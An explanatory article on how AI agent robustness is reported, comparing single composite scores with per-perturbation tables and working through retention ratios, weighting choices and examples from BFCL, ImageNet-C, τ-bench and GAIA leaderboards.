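# Single robustness scores and per-perturbation breakdowns in the evaluation of AI agents

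## What a single robustness score and a per-perturbation table each report

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task over several steps by calling tools, such as a flight database or a web browser, and acting on what they return. Its robustness is its ability to keep completing tasks when a user words the request oddly, a tool breaks or data comes in an unfamiliar format. *Evaluation and Benchmarking of LLM Agents* (Mohammadi, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares testing a language model alone to examining an engine, and testing an agent to examining the whole car under various driving conditions.

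Many benchmarks test agents only with clear requests and tools that always work. Gupta (2026), in *ReliabilityBench*, instead considers what a company running a travel-booking agent would want to know, which is how many bookings succeed out of 1,000 attempts when customers phrase the same request in different ways and outside services sometimes fail.

Researchers measure an agent's robustness by running the same tasks with and without perturbations. A perturbation is a deliberate change to the request, context, tools or environment that leaves the task solvable, and perturbations of the same kind form a perturbation family. The run without perturbations, called the clean run, is the baseline. After testing an agent on several families, researchers can report a composite score, which is one number computed from all the families, or a robustness profile, which is a table with a separate result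 for each family.

### Four common families

Rewording is the simplest perturbation. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) take a carefully written question about the population of a capital city and, without changing its answer, reword it as a hurried user might type it: "population of capital of the country w/ eiffel tower? (most recent census)".

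A tool fault comes later, after the agent has started work. *AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tests this by making the agent's first tool call return an error, such as a timeout message. The agent earns full credit if it tries again with the correct tool and none if it gives up.

The third family of perturbations changes the format of the data but not the facts. Rabanser and colleagues rename the field "flight_number" to "flightNumber" and change a departure time from 14:00:00 to 2:00 PM in the records that an airline customer-service agent reads.

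Missing information is the hardest family to build fairly, because deleting a fact can make a task impossible. *AgentPerturb* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes a finance task in which an agent works out how much value an acquisition adds. The correct method is to subtract the earnings multiple paid for the target (4.5) from the multiple at which the buyer trades (17.1), then multiply by the target's earnings of $466 million, which gives $5,871.6 million. The perturbation deletes the 17.1 from notes carried over from an earlier conversation. The agent can still find the figure in two places in a slide deck, or ask the user for it. It did neither, and instead multiplied the two numbers it had left and reported $2,097 million.

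Testers can attribute a failure to the agent only if the altered task can still be solved. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) require this in *AgentNoiseBench* for that reason. Xu and colleagues have a separate language model check every altered task and reject any whose goal has changed or that can no longer be solved.

Researchers group perturbations into families differently. Wang and colleagues use two broad families, user noise and tool noise. Xu and colleagues use twelve, and Zhou and colleagues sort 22 types of perturbation into four groups. A "per-perturbation table" can therefore have two rows or more than twenty, and each row of a coarse table is already an average over different types of perturbation.

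### Measuring the loss

Let C be an agent's success rate on clean runs and P its success rate under perturbation. Three measures of the loss are in use:

- The absolute drop is C − P, in percentage points.
- The retention ratio is P / C, the success under perturbation as a fraction of clean success.
- Relative degradation is (C − P) / C, the share of clean success lost. It equals one minus the retention ratio.

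The results that Xu and colleagues report for one model, Tencent's Hunyuan-3-High, show how far these can diverge. They tested it on two benchmarks: APEX-Agents, made up of professional tasks in banking, consulting and law, and Toolathlon, made up of long workflows across software applications. (APEX-Agents gives partial credit, so its figures are average marks rather than strict success rates.)

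| Benchmark | Clean | Perturbed | Absolute drop | Retention ratio | Relative degradation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| APEX-Agents | 64.0 | 54.1 | 9.9 points | 0.85 | 15.5% |
| Toolathlon | 16.0 | 8.3 | 7.7 points | 0.52 | 48.1% |

The model's absolute drop was slightly smaller on Toolathlon, but its relative degradation was three times as large, at almost half its clean score. A model that starts at 16 can lose at most 16 points, so even a small drop can be a large share of its score. Xu and colleagues divide the drop by the clean score so that weak models don't look robust for this reason. The practice is older than agent testing. *PromptRobust* (2023), a study of hostile changes to language model prompts, introduced a relative measure called the performance drop rate because baseline performance varied so much between models and datasets.

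Dividing by the clean score creates the opposite problem. Of the ten models in *AgentPerturb*, Kimi-K3 had the smallest relative loss on APEX-Agents, 2.5%, with its score falling from 40.0 to 39.0. GPT-5.6-Sol lost 5.7% but still scored 80.6. Almost anyone choosing between the two for that kind of work would take GPT-5.6-Sol, so a retention ratio without the clean score is close to useless for that choice.

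Ratios are also unreliable when the clean score is low or zero. *A Novel Metric for Measuring the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2024) points out that a rise in score from 0.1 to 0.8 counts as a degradation of −700%, while the reverse fall counts as only 87.5%. A few improvements can therefore outweigh many losses when testers average ratios computed for each example. If the clean score is zero and the perturbed score is not, the ratio is undefined. Computing one ratio from the totals over many tasks avoids most of these problems. Rabanser and colleagues do this and also cap the ratio at 1, so an agent that does better under perturbation gets no bonus.

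Total success counts don't show which tasks succeeded. Suppose an agent completes 80 of 100 tasks on a clean run and 68 under perturbation, a retention ratio of 0.85. If it failed 8 of those 68 on the clean run, only 60 of the original 80 successes were repeated. *MAGMA-Bench* (2026) counts only these repeated successes, which here gives 60/80, or 0.75. But this stricter figure also reflects random variation between runs. An agent with an independent 80% chance of success on each attempt at any task would score about 0.80 even if the perturbation had no effect.

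Readers also need to check whether a reported decline is absolute or relative. Gupta describes a fall from 96.88% to 88.12% as an 8.8% decline, which is the absolute drop; the relative degradation is 9.0%. The confusion is harmless here because the clean score is close to 100%. For Hunyuan-3-High on Toolathlon, however, the relative degradation is 48.1%, while the absolute drop is 7.7 percentage points.

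### Two agents with the same average

Two hypothetical agents, A and B, each succeed on 80% of clean tasks. Testers run both on four families of perturbations, with the same number of tasks in each family, and average the results.

| Family | Agent A: success | Agent A: retention ratio | Agent B: success | Agent B: retention ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewording | 76% | 0.95 | 68% | 0.85 |
| Changed data format | 76% | 0.95 | 68% | 0.85 |
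| Missing information | 76% | 0.95 | 68% | 0.85 |
| Tool fault | 44% | 0.55 | 68% | 0.85 |
| Average | 68% | 0.85 | 68% | 0.85 |

The two agents have the same composite score. Because both start from 80% success, they also have the same average drop (12 points) and the same average relative degradation (15%). The per-perturbation table shows that Agent A's success rate barely changes under three of the perturbations but falls by almost half under the fourth, while Agent B's falls moderately under all four.

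The tied scores are correct for a user whose disturbances fall evenly across the four families, since A and B will complete the same number of that user's tasks. For other users, the comparison depends on how often tools fail. Let w be the share of a user's disturbed tasks that involve a tool fault, with the rest falling in the other three families. Agent A then succeeds on 76 − 32w percent of disturbed tasks, and B succeeds on 68 percent regardless of w. The two rates are equal when w is one quarter.

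If a travel company's agent depends on an airline's unreliable booking service, half of its disturbed tasks might be tool faults. A would then complete 60% of the disturbed tasks and B would complete 68%, so B is the better choice. At a firm with steady in-house tools and careless customers, only one disturbed task in ten might be a tool fault. A is the better choice there, because it would complete 72.8% of the disturbed tasks, compared with 68% for B. Undisturbed tasks don't affect either choice, since the two agents perform equally well on them.

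This arithmetic counts every failure equally. If a booking that fails after a timeout sometimes charges the customer twice, B becomes the better choice at some share below one quarter.

### Ranking, choosing and repairing

People use robustness results for three jobs: to rank agents, to choose one for a particular deployment, and to find out what to repair.

Ranking agents requires a rule that can order any two of them, and a composite score provides one. A per-perturbation table often leaves the order open, because it puts two agents in order only when one does at least as well as the other in every row. A leads B in three rows and B leads A in one, so the table does not settle their order. Anyone who wants to rank them from the table has to decide how much each row counts, which means building a composite.

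Choosing an agent requires the per-perturbation table and some estimate of the conditions the agent will face. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues, 2026) argues that leaderboards exist to inform such decisions, and that aggregate scores fail to do so because they treat quite different systems as equivalent. A single score is still useful when a buyer knows little about future conditions or has little time. *Position* (2026), which otherwise attacks claims of superiority based on averages, accepts that taking the model with the best mean score is reasonable for many applications. Its counterexample is a buyer who wants a chemistry tutor, picks the model with the best average over 57 school and professional subjects, and finds that it is weak in chemistry. A buyer can use the average to draw up a shortlist, then choose from it by checking the relevant rows of the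 table.

The composite score is nearly useless for deciding what to fix, because agents A and B both score 68 but would gain different amounts from a single repair. Bringing A's success under tool faults up to the clean level of 80 would raise its average to 77. Bringing B's success up to 80 in any one perturbation family would add only 3 points.

Even the table may be too coarse for an engineer. *When Tools Fail* (2026) separates faults by the response they call for. The agent should retry after a temporary fault, switch to another route after a permanent one, and stop in an orderly way if no other route exists. A result of 44% for "tool faults" doesn't show which of these responses A gets wrong. Zheng, Wu and Chang (2026), in *ToolRobustBench*, trace each failure to the earliest step that went wrong, because an agent that passes a bad value to a tool may already have picked the wrong tool.

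### The case for each form

The debate over single scores predates AI agents. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), written with the European Commission's research centre, is a guide for people who rank countries on matters such as competitiveness or technology. It describes two camps. "Aggregators" believe that a single summary score can capture something real and that it attracts the attention of the press and policymakers. "Non-aggregators" prefer to stop at a good set of separate indicators, mainly because they consider the weights used to combine them arbitrary.

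A single robustness score puts any number of agents, or successive versions of one agent, on the same scale. It is also less noisy than a per-family score because it draws on more runs. In *AgentPerturb*, each family contributes 25 runs per model on each benchmark, while the overall score rests on 300. A single score is also harder to cherry-pick. The makers of agent A could truthfully advertise that it keeps 95% of its performance when users reword their requests, and leave out its results under tool faults. A formula fixed in advance would include all four families. This protection depends on the quality of the formula, and the OECD handbook warns that the choice of indicators and weights can itself become a political dispute.

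Supporters of the table reply that the average discards the information users most need. A composite can hide serious failings in one dimension and make the right remedy harder to find, which the handbook lists among the drawbacks of indices whose construction is not transparent. A composite also applies one set of priorities to everyone. *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026) argues for tools that let readers define and compare the slices of performance relevant to their own situation. The travel company and the firm with steady tools get opposite answers when they work out their own averages from the table above, and neither could recover that table from the score of 68.

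Many research teams publish both. Zheng and colleagues report a drop for each perturbation family and an overall score, the plain mean of four family results. Rabanser and colleagues average three retention ratios into a single robustness score, and advise practitioners to examine the individual measures most relevant to their application. The disagreement is over which form should come first and which one a hurried reader will act on.

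## How weights enter a composite score

Most composite scores are weighted averages. If an agent's results in n perturbation families are x₁, x₂ and so on up to xₙ, its score is

S = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

where the weights w are zero or more and add up to 1. The weights in the published formula are called nominal weights. Agents A and B tied at 68 because all four families had a nominal weight of one quarter.

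A family's effective weight is its actual influence on the ranking, which can be very different from its nominal weight. If every agent keeps all of its clean success when tools fail, tool faults can't change any agent's rank, whether their nominal weight is 5% or 50%. Effective weights depend on the formula, how testers put results on a common scale, how much the families overlap, and how much agents differ within each family.

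### Weights in the formula

The robustness score of Rabanser and colleagues is the plain mean of three retention ratios, each capped at 1, for tool faults, changes to the environment (such as renamed fields) and rewordings:

R_robustness = (R_fault + R_environment + R_prompt) / 3

This result then enters an overall reliability score. The other two parts are consistency, which is whether repeated runs of a task go the same way, and predictability, which is whether an agent's stated confidence matches its success:

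R = (R_consistency + R_predictability + R_robustness) / 3

Substituting the first formula into the second gives each perturbation family a nominal weight of one ninth. If an agent's retention ratio under tool faults falls by 0.09, its overall reliability score falls by 0.01.

Both formulas are plain averages, but they don't weight every measurement equally. Predictability is measured only by the Brier score (a measure of the error in stated confidence), so that score gets a third of the total weight, three times as much as tool faults. Consistency includes two measures of the path an agent takes. Rabanser and colleagues average these first so that the path doesn't count double, which gives each measure one eighteenth of the total weight.

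Rabanser and colleagues give no weight to four of their twelve metrics. Two measure aspects of predictability that the Brier score already covers. The other two concern safety: how often an agent breaks a rule, and how much harm follows when it does. Safety has no weight because it matters too much to average. An agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% would still get a good average, so Rabanser and colleagues treat any decline in safety as a hard constraint instead.

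The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL) uses openly unequal weights. Patil, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*, describe it as a test of whether models can correctly call external functions and tools. It is mostly a test of capability, but its fourth version, V4, shows clearly how much a formula can matter. EvalScope's *BFCL-v4*, a guide to running the test with a separate evaluation toolkit, gives these weights:

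| Group | What it tests | Nominal weight |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic | Web search and memory | 40% |
| Multi-turn | Tasks that take several exchanges with a user | 30% |
| Live | Single requests contributed by users | 10% |
| Non-live | Single requests curated by experts | 10% |
| Hallucination | Recognising that no available function fits | 10% |

The agentic score in EvalScope's sample result is the mean of the web search and memory scores, so each counts for half of the agentic share, or 20% of the total. The previous version, V3, had no agentic group. A sample result in EvalScope's *bfcl v3* suggests that non-live, live and multi-turn tests each counted for a third, since the three group scores (0.875, 0.850 and 0.383) average to the overall score of 0.703. A model that gained ten points on both single-request groups, non-live and live, would have gained 6.7 points overall under V3 but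 gains only two under V4.

The weights also raise or lower scores overall. In EvalScope's V4 demonstration, which uses only ten items per test, Qwen-Plus scores 36% on agentic tasks, 38% on multi-turn tasks and 85% or more on the other three groups. Its composite score is 52.1% with the official weights, but would be 67.7% with equal weights for the five groups.

V4 also tests format sensitivity, or how much a model's results change when the prompt's format changes. Berkeley's guide to its test software lists this test as the third part of V4 but doesn't give the weights. The formula that EvalScope documents has no term for it, and the five weights already add up to 100%. So the part of V4 that most resembles a perturbation test has a nominal weight of zero, and a model can be very sensitive to format without dropping in the ranking.

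Zero weights can also arise within a group. Two of the four multi-turn categories, worth 15% of the overall score, withhold a function or detail that the model needs, so at some point it should stop and ask. *Asking Earns Nothing* (2026) found that the official scoring never grades the turn where the model should ask. GPT-5.4 came fourth of eight models on the official multi-turn score, but first of seven when the paper instead scored whether models acted on complete requests and held back on incomplete ones.

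Teams that skip part of a test also change its weights. Berkeley's software counts any category a team hasn't run as zero in the overall score. *ImproveAnyTask* (Yao, Wang et al., 2026) leaves out web search, which requires a paid service, and rescales the remaining weights to add up to 100%. With identical answers, Qwen-Plus would score 41.1% under Berkeley's rule and 51.4% under the rule in *ImproveAnyTask*.

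*Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) leaves out web search and memory, and reports a plain mean of nine columns. Three of the columns measure whether a model recognises that a function is relevant or irrelevant, so that ability makes up a third of the mean, while multi-turn tasks make up a ninth. One of the paper's fine-tuned models improved from 21.9% to 26.6% on multi-turn tasks, but its ability to detect irrelevant functions fell from 88.8% to 75.0% on non-live requests and from 81.1% to 74.4% on live ones. In the nine-column mean, the improvement adds 0.5 points and the two declines take away 2.3. With the official V4 weights, the improvement would add 1.4 points and the declines would take away about 1.0. Together, these changes lower the plain mean but would raise the V4-weighted score.

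### Weights from the choice of baseline

Testers often divide results by a baseline before averaging them, to make easy and hard perturbations comparable. If the baseline differs between families of perturbations, the division changes their relative weights in the composite score.

The best-known example comes from image recognition. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, introduced ImageNet-C, a set of photographs damaged in 15 ways, such as blur, fog and noise, each at five levels of severity. Their summary measure is the mean corruption error. For each type of damage c, testers add up a model's error rates over the five levels and divide by the same total for AlexNet, an older image classifier:

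CE_c = (model's total error on c) / (AlexNet's total error on c)

The mean corruption error is the unweighted average of the 15 ratios, usually written as a percentage. AlexNet scores 100 by definition, and lower scores are better. Hendrycks and Dietterich divide by AlexNet's errors because some types of damage are harder than others. Fog, for example, often hides an object more than a change in brightness does.

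Each ratio has a nominal weight of one fifteenth, but the underlying errors don't count equally. *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning* (Rusak, Schneider and colleagues, 2021) lists AlexNet's error rates, which average 0.565 for changed brightness and 0.923 for impulse noise (scattered specks of wrong colour). One extra percentage point of error therefore adds 1/0.565, or 1.77 points, to the brightness ratio but only 1/0.923, or 1.08 points, to the impulse-noise ratio, so a point of brightness error counts about 1.63 times as much.

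Dividing by AlexNet's error reduces the weight of changes on noisy images, which could otherwise dominate the average because AlexNet got most of those images wrong and left a model more room to improve. But someone who sorts photographs cares how many of them a new model gets wrong, and AlexNet's performance has no bearing on that. Hendrycks and Dietterich write that "any baseline will do", which is true of putting results on a common scale, though the weights still depend on the baseline. A baseline that fails on every image would make all errors count equally.

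Their other measure, the relative mean corruption error, is closer to the relative degradation used for agents. It subtracts the clean error from both the model's error and AlexNet's to isolate the harm done by the corruption, then divides the model's increase by AlexNet's. AlexNet's clean error is 43.5%, and brightness changes add 13 points to it while impulse noise adds 49. An extra point lost to brightness therefore counts about 3.8 times as much as one lost to impulse noise.

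The two measures lead to different conclusions about progress. ResNet-50, a later classifier, has a mean corruption error of 76.7, well below AlexNet's 100. Yet Hendrycks and Dietterich found that, by the relative measure, robustness appears to have declined between AlexNet and the ResNet models. Impulse noise shows how both can be true. ResNet-50's error rate on those images is about 77%, against 92% for AlexNet, but its clean error is only 23.9%, so the noise raises its error rate by 53 points, compared with 49 for AlexNet.

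A retention ratio divides an agent's success rate under each perturbation family by its success rate without perturbations. The divisor is the same for every family, so dividing by it doesn't change the families' relative weights in the composite score.

### Overlap between families

Testers also set weights when they decide what counts as a separate family. Suppose the testers of agents A and B split rewording into three families (typing errors, paraphrases and translations), and each agent gets the same result in all three as it did for rewording as a whole. There are now six families, and a plain mean gives A 70.7% and B 68%. If the testers instead split tool faults into timeouts and error messages and leave rewording whole, the plain mean gives A 63.2% and B 68%. The ranking changes only because the families are divided differently. The OECD handbook on composite indicators calls this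 problem double counting, and warns that it can arise whenever an index combines strongly correlated indicators.

Real overlap is rarely complete. Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks*, devised a way to measure it and applied it to ImageNet-C. They train three copies of the same network. One sees images with damage of type 1 during training, another sees damage of type 2, and the third, called the standard model, sees only clean images. They then measure how far training on one type of damage protects a model against the other. Let R(m, c) be the retention ratio of model m on damage c, with m₁ and m₂ the models trained on c₁ and c₂. The overlapping score is

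O = max{0, ½ × [ (R(m₁, c₂) − R(standard, c₂)) / (R(m₂, c₂) − R(standard, c₂)) + (R(m₂, c₁) − R(standard, c₁)) / (R(m₁, c₁) − R(standard, c₁)) ]}

Each fraction is the protection gained from training on the other type of damage divided by the protection gained from training on the same type. If training on blur gives half as much protection against noise as training on noise does, and vice versa, the score is 0.5. The score is 1 when the two types are identical and 0 when training on one gives no protection against the other.

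Laugros and colleagues trained thirty models on a subset of 100 image categories. The kinds of noise overlapped heavily, and the types of damage that spoil fine texture (noise, blur, pixelation and JPEG compression) also overlapped with one another. Two network designs gave very similar results, which suggests that the overlap doesn't depend much on the design.

They then divided the benchmark in two. Set 1 contained the eight types that overlapped most with the rest, namely the three noises, the four blurs and pixelation. Set 2 contained the other seven, among them fog, brightness and contrast. They compared a standard ResNet-50 with four models that earlier researchers had shown to be robust on ImageNet-C. The scores are corruption errors, so lower is better, and the brackets show the change from the standard model:

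| Model | Set 1 | Set 2 | Border | Obstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 81 | 73 | 53 | 63 |
| SIN+IN | 71 (−10) | 68 (−5) | 56 (+3) | 69 (+6) |
| AugMix | 66 (−15) | 65 (−8) | 50 (−3) | 63 (0) |
| ANT | 60 (−21) | 68 (−5) | 58 (+5) | 71 (+8) |
| DeepAugment | 59 (−22) | 63 (−10) | 60 (+7) | 72 (+9) |

Three of the four models improved about twice as much on Set 1 as on Set 2, and ANT improved about four times as much. Set 1 has 8 of the 15 types, which gives it a nominal weight of 53%, but it accounts for 68% to 83% of each model's total improvement. Progress against noise and blur counts toward the composite score eight times, once for each type in Set 1.

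The last two columns show results for damage outside the benchmark. "Border" paints over the edges of an image, and "obstruction" covers a random square. Laugros and colleagues chose them because they did not overlap with any of the 15 types in ImageNet-C. Three of the four "robust" models did worse than the standard model on both. AugMix did slightly better on borders and the same on obstructions. Both types had a nominal weight of zero in ImageNet-C, and no type in the benchmark measured robustness to them indirectly.

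Laugros and colleagues attribute the larger improvement on Set 1 directly to the benchmark's imbalance. This is plausible, since three of the four models were designed to resist common damage and their developers used ImageNet-C as a reference. But noise and blur may be easier to train against, and the standard model had more room to improve on Set 1. To correct the imbalance, they propose adding a type of damage only if it doesn't overlap with those already included. But if most real photographs are blurry, a benchmark with several kinds of blur may be weighted correctly for the people who use it.

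The weighting could change a ranking. ANT beats AugMix by 6 points on Set 1 and loses by 3 on Set 2, so AugMix scores higher overall if Set 1 has a weight of less than one third. Counting all eight overlapping types as a single type would give Set 1 a weight of one eighth.

### Differences in spread

A family on which agents hardly differ has little effect on their order. Princeton's *Robustness on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, a results page for the metrics of Rabanser and colleagues, shows this with 13 agents. τ-bench simulates customer service, and the "clean" version keeps the 26 airline tasks that remained after checks for errors in the original 50. The last four columns are retention ratios and their mean:

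| Rank | Clean success | Tool faults | Changed format | Rewording | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78.5% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| 2 | 44.6% | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 3 | 80.8% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| 4 | 56.2% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.97 |
| 5 | 67.7% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.96 |
| 6 | 65.4% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| 7 | 59.2% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.95 |
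| 8 | 83.1% | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| 9 | 72.3% | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.93 |
| 10 | 73.8% | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| 11 | 50.0% | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| 12 | 32.1% | 1.00 | 0.72 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| 13 | 42.3% | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.74 | 0.85 |

The order of the top seven depends almost entirely on their rewording scores. All seven score 1.00 for changed formats and six score 1.00 for tool faults, but their rewording scores fall from 0.98 to 0.84. This fits Rabanser and colleagues' conclusion that most models score near the maximum on faults and formats but still differ on rewording.

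The pattern doesn't hold lower in the ranking. The twelfth agent has the best rewording result, a perfect 1.00, but ranks second to last because it keeps only 0.72 of its success when formats change. Most agents are at the ceiling for changed formats, but four fall below it, which gives this family the widest spread.

Effective weights can be estimated by asking how much of the variation in the composite comes from each family:

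effective weight of family i = wᵢ × Cov(xᵢ, S) / Var(S)

Var(S) is the variance of the composite score across agents. Cov(xᵢ, S) is the covariance between the family's results and the composite, which is large when agents that do well in the family also tend to do well overall. It depends on the spread within the family and on the family's correlation with the others. The effective weights add up to 100%, although one of them can be negative. Applied to the rounded figures in the table, with a nominal weight of one third for each family, the formula gives:

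| Agents included | Tool faults | Changed format | Rewording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top seven | −6% | 0% | 106% |
| All thirteen | 35% | 32% | 33% |
| All except the last | 11% | 87% | 2% |

With all 13 agents, the effective weights almost equal the nominal ones, but this is a coincidence caused by the last-ranked agent, which is far behind on both tool faults and rewording. Without it, changed formats account for 87% of the variation and rewording for almost none, because agents with excellent rewording results are at both the top and bottom of the ranking. The tool-fault figure for the top seven is negative because the only one of them to lose anything to faults ranks second.

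So a leaderboard's effective weights change when an agent joins or leaves, even if the formula stays the same. Estimates from 13 agents are also unreliable, and they describe variation in scores, which is only a rough guide to influence on ranks.

Robustness as a whole makes up one third of overall reliability but has less influence than that weight suggests. The agents' robustness scores differ much less than their reliability scores, which run from 0.68 to 0.88 on the same page, and the same calculation gives robustness an effective weight of about 10%. An agent's place in the reliability ranking depends mostly on consistency and predictability.

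Testers affect the spread of agents' scores when they choose how severe to make a perturbation. Rabanser and colleagues inject tool faults with a probability of 0.2 and change formats at "medium" intensity. More frequent faults would probably bring some agents below the maximum score and give the fault family more influence on the composite, even with the same nominal weight. The cap of 1 on retention ratios reduces the spread because it removes any differences among agents that do better under perturbation than on clean runs.

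One possible correction is to standardise each family by dividing its results by their standard deviation, which gives all families the same spread. But this can turn trivial differences into large ones. Under tool faults, six of the top seven agents score 1.00 and the other scores 0.98. After standardising, that gap of 0.02 would count for slightly more than the whole range of rewording results, from 0.84 to 0.98. For an agent that completes about 12 of 26 clean tasks, 0.02 is roughly a quarter of one task per run.

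### When the weights can change the order

Disputes about weights only matter if other reasonable weights would produce another order. For two agents X and Y, let dᵢ be X's result in family i minus Y's. The difference between their composite scores is

S_X − S_Y = w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + wₙdₙ

Agent X ranks above agent Y when the weighted sum of their score differences (X minus Y) across perturbation families is positive. If X does at least as well as Y in every family, no term is negative, so no choice of weights can put Y ahead. If each agent leads in at least one family, the ranking depends on the weights, because either agent can be ranked first by putting nearly all the weight on a family where it leads.

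For example, agent B overtakes agent A once tool faults carry more than one quarter of the weight.

The 13 agents on the Princeton page form 78 pairs. In 38 of them, going by the rounded figures, one agent does at least as well as the other in all three families, so no choice of weights can reverse their order. The order of the other 40 depends on the weights, in some pairs much more than in others. The top agent can lose first place only to the one ranked twelfth, and only if rewording counts more than 14 times as much as changed formats. Weights drawn at random, with every combination equally likely, would produce this result about 7% of the time.

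The seventh and eighth agents are much harder to separate. The seventh leads by 0.03 on tool faults and 0.07 on changed formats, and trails by 0.09 on rewording. Raising the weight of rewording from 33.3% to just over 35.7%, with the other two sharing the rest equally, reverses their order. With random weights, the eighth agent would score higher about 42% of the time. A ranking that lists one above the other without mentioning how easily the order changes makes it look more certain than it is.

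An agent can have higher retention ratios than another in every family and still complete fewer tasks under perturbation, if its clean score is much lower. The second agent has a higher ratio than the eighth in all three families, so it ranks higher on robustness under any weights. But it completes about 44% of tasks when tools fail or users reword their requests, while the eighth completes about 81% when tools fail and 77% when users reword their requests.

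### Equal, frequency-based and expert weights

Rabanser and colleagues use equal weights by default and accept that other deployments may need different ones. People usually defend equal weights by saying that nobody has a good reason to prefer one family to another. They are also easy to check and hard to adjust in favour of a particular agent.

Equal weights can also be defended as a precaution. With four perturbation families, each gets 25% of the weight, so a user who meets only one family has 75% of the score's weight on perturbations they never meet. Any other set of weights would give some family less than 25% and serve a user who meets only that family even worse. Equal weights therefore minimize the worst possible mismatch, which is a sensible aim for a public leaderboard whose readers have very different needs.

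This defence only works if the list of families is reasonable, and the example of splitting rewording into three shows how easily the list can bias the result. The OECD handbook notes that equal weighting is still a choice of weights, and that it can hide the lack of a statistical or empirical basis for the index. Equal nominal weights also don't guarantee equal influence, as the Princeton results show.

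Weights based on how often each disturbance occurs have the clearest meaning. If the results are success rates and the weights match the user's own mix of disturbances, the composite is the share of disturbed tasks that the agent will complete. Hendrycks and Dietterich define robustness to damaged images similarly, as average accuracy across types of damage, weighted by their real-world frequency. Their benchmark doesn't include these frequencies, though, and the mean corruption error weights the 15 ratios equally.

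The number of test items in a category is a poor substitute for how often users make that kind of request. In *How should we calculate the overall accuracy for V2-Live dataset?*, an online discussion about an earlier version of BFCL, the developers explain that they weighted some categories by their number of entries so that the score would "reflect the real-life composition" of requests. The same rule caused trouble when they extended it to the whole live dataset, because about half of the entries test whether a model recognises an irrelevant function. Requests that none of an agent's tools can fulfil are unlikely to make up half of real use.

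A company with records of its own agent's work can set better weights by counting how often tools fail and how often customers leave out details. It would still need to update the counts, since a new supplier or group of customers can change them within weeks. The company should also multiply each perturbation family's frequency by the cost of a failure, since a failure after a tool fault might cost five times as much as one after a rewording. The composite then measures expected loss, and a rare family can have a large weight if its failures are expensive.

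Experts can set the weights by judgement when there are no records. In budget allocation, a method in the OECD handbook, each expert divides a fixed number of points among the indicators. Experts usually think of the points as a measure of importance, but in a weighted average the points determine how large a gain on one indicator offsets a loss on another. An expert who gives 40 points to tool faults and 20 to rewording has agreed, perhaps without realising it, that a gain of 20 percentage points in success under rewording makes up for a loss of 10 under tool faults. Before fixing the weights, testers can ask the experts whether they accept that trade.

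## How an average hides a severe failure in one family

If an expert accepts that a gain of 20 points on rewording makes up for a loss of 10 on tool faults, that trade applies whether success under tool faults falls from 90% to 80% or from 10% to zero. Averages allow this compensation, meaning that strength in one family offsets weakness in another. An agent can therefore fail badly under one kind of perturbation and still have a respectable composite score.

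### How far one family can fall

Suppose the composite S is the unweighted mean of an agent's scores in k families. If one score drops by d and the others stay the same, S drops by d/k. A gain of d/(k − 1) in each of the other scores cancels the drop in S.

The same arithmetic gives the worst result that can lie behind a given composite. If no result can exceed 1, as with capped retention ratios, the weakest family is at its lowest when all the others are perfect. It then stands at

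x_min = 1 − k(1 − S)

or at zero if the formula gives a negative number.

| Number of families | Fall in the composite when one family loses 0.30 | Gain in each other family that cancels it | Lowest possible family result behind a composite of 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.100 | 0.150 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 0.075 | 0.100 | 0.80 |
| 12 | 0.025 | 0.027 | 0.40 |
| 22 | 0.014 | 0.014 | 0 |

Adding families makes a test more thorough but makes the composite a weaker guarantee about any one family. With three families, a composite of 0.95 rules out any result below 0.85. With 22, the number of perturbation types in *AgentRobustBench*, an agent could fail every task in one family and still score just over 0.95.

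Each round of averaging shrinks the effect of a loss in one family. Under the scoring used by Rabanser and colleagues, a loss of 0.30 in one family lowers the robustness score by 0.10 and the overall reliability score by only 0.033.

### Near-ties on GAIA

GAIA is a benchmark of questions for general assistants, each with one checkable answer. Answering them takes web browsing, work with files and several steps of reasoning. Rabanser and colleagues run agents on 165 of these tasks, and Princeton's *Robustness on GAIA* listed 12 agents in June 2026. The three middle columns are retention ratios:

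| Rank | Clean success | Tool faults | Changed format | Rewording | Robustness | Overall reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.76 |
| 2 | 50.1% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.78 |
| 3 | 71.5% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.82 |
| 4 | 74.7% | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 42.6% | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.74 |
| 6 | 62.4% | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.77 |
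| 7 | 29.9% | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.74 |
| 8 | 22.0% | 0.81 | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| 9 | 20.0% | 0.87 | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| 10 | 28.1% | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.63 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| 11 | 27.9% | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| 12 | 34.7% | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.72 |

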